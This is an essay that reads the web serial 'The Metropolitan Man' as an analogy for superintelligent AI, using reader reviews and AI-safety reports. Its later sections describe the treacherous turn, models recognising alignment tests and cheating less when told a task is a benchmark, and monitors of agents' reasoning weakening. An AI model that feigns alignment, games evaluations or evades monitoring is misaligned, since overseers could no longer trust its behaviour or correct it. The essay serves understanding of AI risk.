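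None of this shows what Superman will be like in 20 years. He also intends to start using his powers fully, so Luthor may never again get as good a chance to kill him. This is the best argument for striking at once, and countries have started preventive wars on similar reasoning.

To answer Luthor's case, Superman needed to offer something that would protect people even if he changed. According to Fanlore, r/rational readers were still discussing what that might be in December 2015, in a thread titled "End of The Metropolitan Man: what should Superman have offered?"

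One possible answer comes from an episode of the television series *Superman & Lois*, reviewed in The A.V. Club's *Superman & Lois lets its characters act like grown-ups*. A general wants to dispose of his anti-Superman weapons and several warehouses of kryptonite, but Superman, who had opposed the stockpile, now argues that people should have a fail-safe against him.

Wales's Superman could have offered to let people keep kryptonite in places he couldn't see into, but it would matter a great deal who held it. Suppose 12 governments each have enough to kill him, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to. The chance that at least one does is 46%, so the unilateralist's curse applies again. If all 12 had to agree, a single holdout could protect a Superman who really had turned on humanity, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as the same curse in reverse. If each government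 has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance of at least one holdout is also 46%. Requiring any seven of the 12 to agree brings the chance of each kind of error below 1 in 10,000. The 2013 draft of "The Unilateralist's Curse" recommended this general approach of building institutions that make it less likely that anyone can act alone.

A stockpile wouldn't stop a Superman who struck first, because he could cross an ocean before seven governments could vote. He would have to do more, perhaps spend part of each day within reach of the weapon, so that his absence would serve as a warning. Luthor would also have had to give up his own kryptonite. His promise was the one that needed checking, but Superman had no way to verify his good faith either.

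Luthor could have asked for terms like these. Refusing an offer he couldn't verify is understandable, but killing Superman without first trying to get a better one is much harder to defend.

### The argument over the ending

The TV Tropes reviewer who hated the ending thought Luthor revealed himself as a villain by turning the offer down, because it was reasonable even from his own point of view. A reader quoted on Fanlore thought he would never have accepted, although the world would have been greater if he had. Brodski similarly felt that the two men couldn't team up and still be who they are. Both may well be right about Luthor's character, but their view damages his argument, because if no offer could have changed his mind, he had stopped weighing risks.

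If Luthor won by luck, as the Fanlore reader thought, his victory does little to justify the decision, just as getting home safely doesn't justify driving drunk.

Quinn Dougherty, reviewing the book on Goodreads, reluctantly rooted for Luthor. Dougherty argued that it hardly matters whether Superman is wise and kind or dull and unstable, because his existence does so much damage to humanity's expected future. But this compares a world with Superman to a world without him, whereas Luthor had to choose between leaving him alone, bargaining with him and trying to kill him, which might fail. Another Goodreads reviewer first called the ending "tragic but perhaps necessary", but after rereading the book was more sympathetic to Superman and more sceptical of Luthor. The killing was necessary only if no safer arrangement would have worked, and Luthor killed Superman before anyone could find out whether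 one would.

Luthor wins, but Lane rebukes him and he half agrees with her, which counts against the complaint that the story takes his side. Eric, on Goodreads, wished the book had explored Luthor's doubts properly. According to a 2018 Goodreads review, Wales wrote in his post-mortem that the ending is the weakest part of the story. Median Nick, another reader quoted on Fanlore, could see from Luthor's point of view why he acts as he does but was never fully convinced, and found Superman more humane than either Luthor or Lane.

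## Superman as a stand-in for superintelligent AI

Shrilaxmi, who reviewed the book on Goodreads in June 2025, was reminded of AI and took Superman as a stand-in for anything powerful and hard to understand. Shrilaxmi also enjoyed inventing experiments that might reveal the nature of something so unknowable, which is roughly what people who test AI models do. Shrilaxmi added that most of their other recent reading had prompted the same thought, so the connection may partly reflect when the review was written.

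Wales's summary calls Superman "an alien god" and doesn't mention AI, so it is safest to credit the AI reading to readers like Shrilaxmi. The dates encourage that reading, but they don't show that Wales or Nick Bostrom influenced the other. Bostrom, who co-wrote the papers on the unilateralist's curse, published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a superintelligent AI could escape human control, in July 2014. Wales posted his last chapter that month, but he had been posting since May.

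### Where the comparison holds

Nobody can keep Superman's power in check. No AI system is in that position today, but some people who build AI think one could be. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain", and he treats losing control of a model as a real possibility. Superman is therefore more like the AI systems people expect or fear than the ones they use now.

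People can judge Superman's values only from his behaviour. Daniel Bensen, another Goodreads reviewer, noticed that no scene takes Superman's point of view, so readers have to guess his motives much as Luthor and Lane do. AI developers have a similar problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment (how closely a system's goals match its developers' intentions), but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to game those tests.

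Superman also does so much good that people come to depend on him, and Lawton, his prisoner, can't survive without him. Amodei expects AI to bring enormous benefits in medicine, science and reducing poverty, which he gives as one reason not to stop developing it. Removing something does more harm the more people rely on it, even if it was always dangerous.

Wales could hardly have planned the last likeness in such detail in 2014. Superman's ship built him from a survey of the Earth, and developers now train language models on huge quantities of human writing. Both can seem very human. In his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes an argument by the blogger Scott Alexander that helps explain why this is only partly reassuring. Alexander points out that nearly all moral systems agree that stealing from the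 poor is bad and giving to charity is good, because people designed them around the same familiar cases. In extreme cases, the systems recommend very different things. A utilitarian might fill the universe with drugged rats, and a religious believer might end up singing hymns forever inside a giant jewelled cube.

Superman's upbringing taught him how a decent man treats his neighbours, but it didn't prepare him to decide how many wicked inhabitants would justify destroying a city. An AI that has learned good manners from ordinary conversations could be just as unprepared for great power.

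### Where it breaks down

Luthor has no say in whether Superman exists, whereas people build AI by choice. Amodei thinks the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, which is how Luthor treats Superman when he cites a thousand-to-one chance. Even Luthor's odds weren't really fixed, because Calhoun's provocations probably raised the chance of disaster and Lane's companionship may have lowered it.

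There is also only one Superman, so he has nobody to conspire with, and killing him removes the danger, at least until somebody uses the ship to build another. An AI model can have many copies that could work together, and deleting one leaves the others running.

Developers can retrain an AI and partly inspect it, but nobody can do either to Superman. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes one common method of inspection in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A second AI model reads the actions of an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) and its written reasoning about its plans, and tries to stop the agent before it does harm.

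But this advantage is shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's article, tracked the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving model and found that many are weakening, some faster than expected.

Finally, Superman has far more power than wisdom. A Goodreads reviewer called Screw Driver complained that he is strong and dangerous "but also stupid". A superintelligence would instead start with intelligence and have to use it to get power. Luthor survives for most of the book because Superman doesn't work out what he is doing. Superman suddenly becomes sharper near the end, which some readers found hard to believe, but it doesn't save him. Luthor's success is therefore poor evidence that people could outwit a superintelligence, which would be better at plotting than Luthor.

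### The treacherous turn

*Superintelligence* describes a danger that Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Suppose a weak AI has goals its developers wouldn't like. If they found out, they would retrain it or switch it off, so it has a good reason to cooperate. As it becomes more intelligent, it also gets better at recognising what they want to see. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it no longer needs to pretend, and it pursues the goals it had all along. Until then, a friendly AI and a hostile one could have equally good records.

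As far as Superman knows, nobody on Earth can hurt him, so if he were hostile, he would have little reason to hide it. His kindness is therefore better evidence of his present motives than an AI's good behaviour in a test.

Suppose an observer initially thinks hostility and friendliness are equally likely. A friendly AI always passes its tests, and a hostile one passes 99% of the time by pretending to be friendly. A pass lowers the chance of hostility only from 50% to 49.7%. Now suppose that a hostile Superman, with nothing to fear, would have only a 1% chance of behaving kindly for several months. If he does, the chance that he is hostile falls from 50% to about 1%. These figures are made up, but the difference between the two cases comes from whether the being has a reason to pretend.

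AI models are getting better at recognising tests. According to AISI, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models in a few months. One of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

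There is also some early evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an easy way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested only the prompt change that had seemed most telling in earlier work, and called the results very tentative. Cheating on a task is also very different from plotting against humanity. Still, on this task, a test that included the line would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of about five.

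Repeated testing can catch even a model that usually recognises tests. If a hostile model suspected a test 96% of the time, behaved perfectly when it did and misbehaved when it didn't, one test would have a 4% chance of catching it, but 100 independent tests would have a 98% chance. Testers can run the same model as often as they like, while Luthor has only one Superman and can't replay events to see whether they go differently. Making the tests independent is difficult, though. If the model recognises all 100 by the same clue, they are little more useful than one test.

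A review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows that much of the present reassurance about AI risk comes from the models' weakness. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

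Superman's motives look good and Luthor worries about his strength, whereas METR was unsure of the models' motives and took comfort from their limits. Those limits will stop being reassuring as the models improve. METR also had to rely entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, although it did neither.

### A change of heart

Luthor fears that Superman, even if he is sincere today, could break down or slowly come to see things differently. This isn't really a treacherous turn, because Superman wouldn't be deceiving anyone now.

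Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. Superman fits the second description. He spares nearly everyone, but Calhoun kept looking for a situation in which he wouldn't and eventually found one. AI developers try to find such situations before they release a model, whereas Calhoun tested Superman in Metropolis, on real victims.

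Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. Superman changes in a similar way shortly before he dies, when he decides to use his powers fully. Until then he has fit his rescues around a newspaper job, so his earlier behavior is a limited guide to how he would act if he used his powers full-time.

Anthropic uses its experience with earlier models as evidence about newer ones, which is reasonable as long as the newer ones aren't too different. If a new model turns out badly and its developers notice in time, they can go back to the old one, which Luthor couldn't do because there was no earlier Superman.

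### Holding back

Luthor acts alone to kill someone who already exists. An AI developer acting alone has the much gentler option of waiting before building the next system. Waiting kills no one, and the developer can resume work if it turns out to be a mistake.

Anthropic recently did this on a small scale. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. The delay runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks. It is mainly meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

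The delay probably won't postpone dangerous capabilities by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks, based on a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues.

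Lifland was more hopeful about another of Anthropic's experiments, in which the company waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. If Anthropic continued this throughout the period of fastest progress, the group predicts that the waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

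One developer's restraint is fairly safe but does little to prevent superintelligence, because other companies can still build it. Luthor's attack was dangerous but, as it turned out, decisive, because one person can kill Superman. In AI, the unilateralist's curse applies to developers who build rather than those who refrain, since only one has to go ahead. Luthor's closest counterpart may therefore be a company that decides to build based on its own estimate of the risk.

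Such a company can make a respectable argument against stopping alone. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposed that things have about an 80% chance of going right if a careful company moves quickly, but only about 60% if a different company does. The argument holds if those numbers are right, but they are as hard to check as Luthor's thousand-to-one odds, and the company has a financial interest in the answer.

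Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether the delay was a real sacrifice or just a convenient gap between training runs. Superman faced the same problem and couldn't make his commitments credible. AI companies can make theirs more credible because outsiders can inspect them. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some.

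Lifland supports that proposal but disagrees with Amodei about how much slowing down is needed. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them very small will take many years. The United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so he wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that fails and China is determined to race, he wants development to resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing the race. Which of them is right depends mostly on how long it will take to learn to build a safe superintelligence, and nobody has a reliable estimate. Both men, however, want agreements that bind people other than themselves, which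 Luthor never tried to get.

### Fear of unfamiliar minds

A story in which a clever man kills a kindly alien because the alien might turn dangerous could teach readers to treat every unfamiliar mind as an enemy. In Carlsmith's summary, the economist Robin Hanson similarly accuses people who warn of AI risk of "othering" AIs and of wanting too much control over the values that shape the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this implausible but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort. Luthor gives the complaint plenty of support, particularly when he calls Superman the end of human potential.

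The best reply is that the distrust is of complete power, which humans shouldn't have either. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's view as a worry about giving AIs total control over the future when their values differ from ours. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful mind that pursues slightly wrong values to the extreme could produce a future with almost nothing good in it. Carlsmith asks why this shouldn't apply to people, whose values also differ, and gives Stalin as an obvious example of someone who shouldn't be in charge. Superman's case supports the reply. He is an artificial being modelled on humans, but he would be no safer if he had been born human, and Luthor would be much more frightening with the same powers.

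Carlsmith also shows how this reasoning can go wrong. If even small differences in values are intolerable, then each person should consider everyone else unfit to hold power and want to rule alone. Even ruling alone isn't safe, because reading a book or falling in love might slightly change the ruler's values. Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky doesn't go this far.

Luthor can't accept Superman because Superman might change, but he comes close to having the same unchecked power himself. He allows nobody to overrule him, and he ends up with the alien technology. He never seems to ask whether he might change too. Carlsmith advises people to be wary of dwelling on how good the future would be if a particular person or AI controlled all of it. Luthor would have done better to ask how to keep anyone, himself included, from having that much control.
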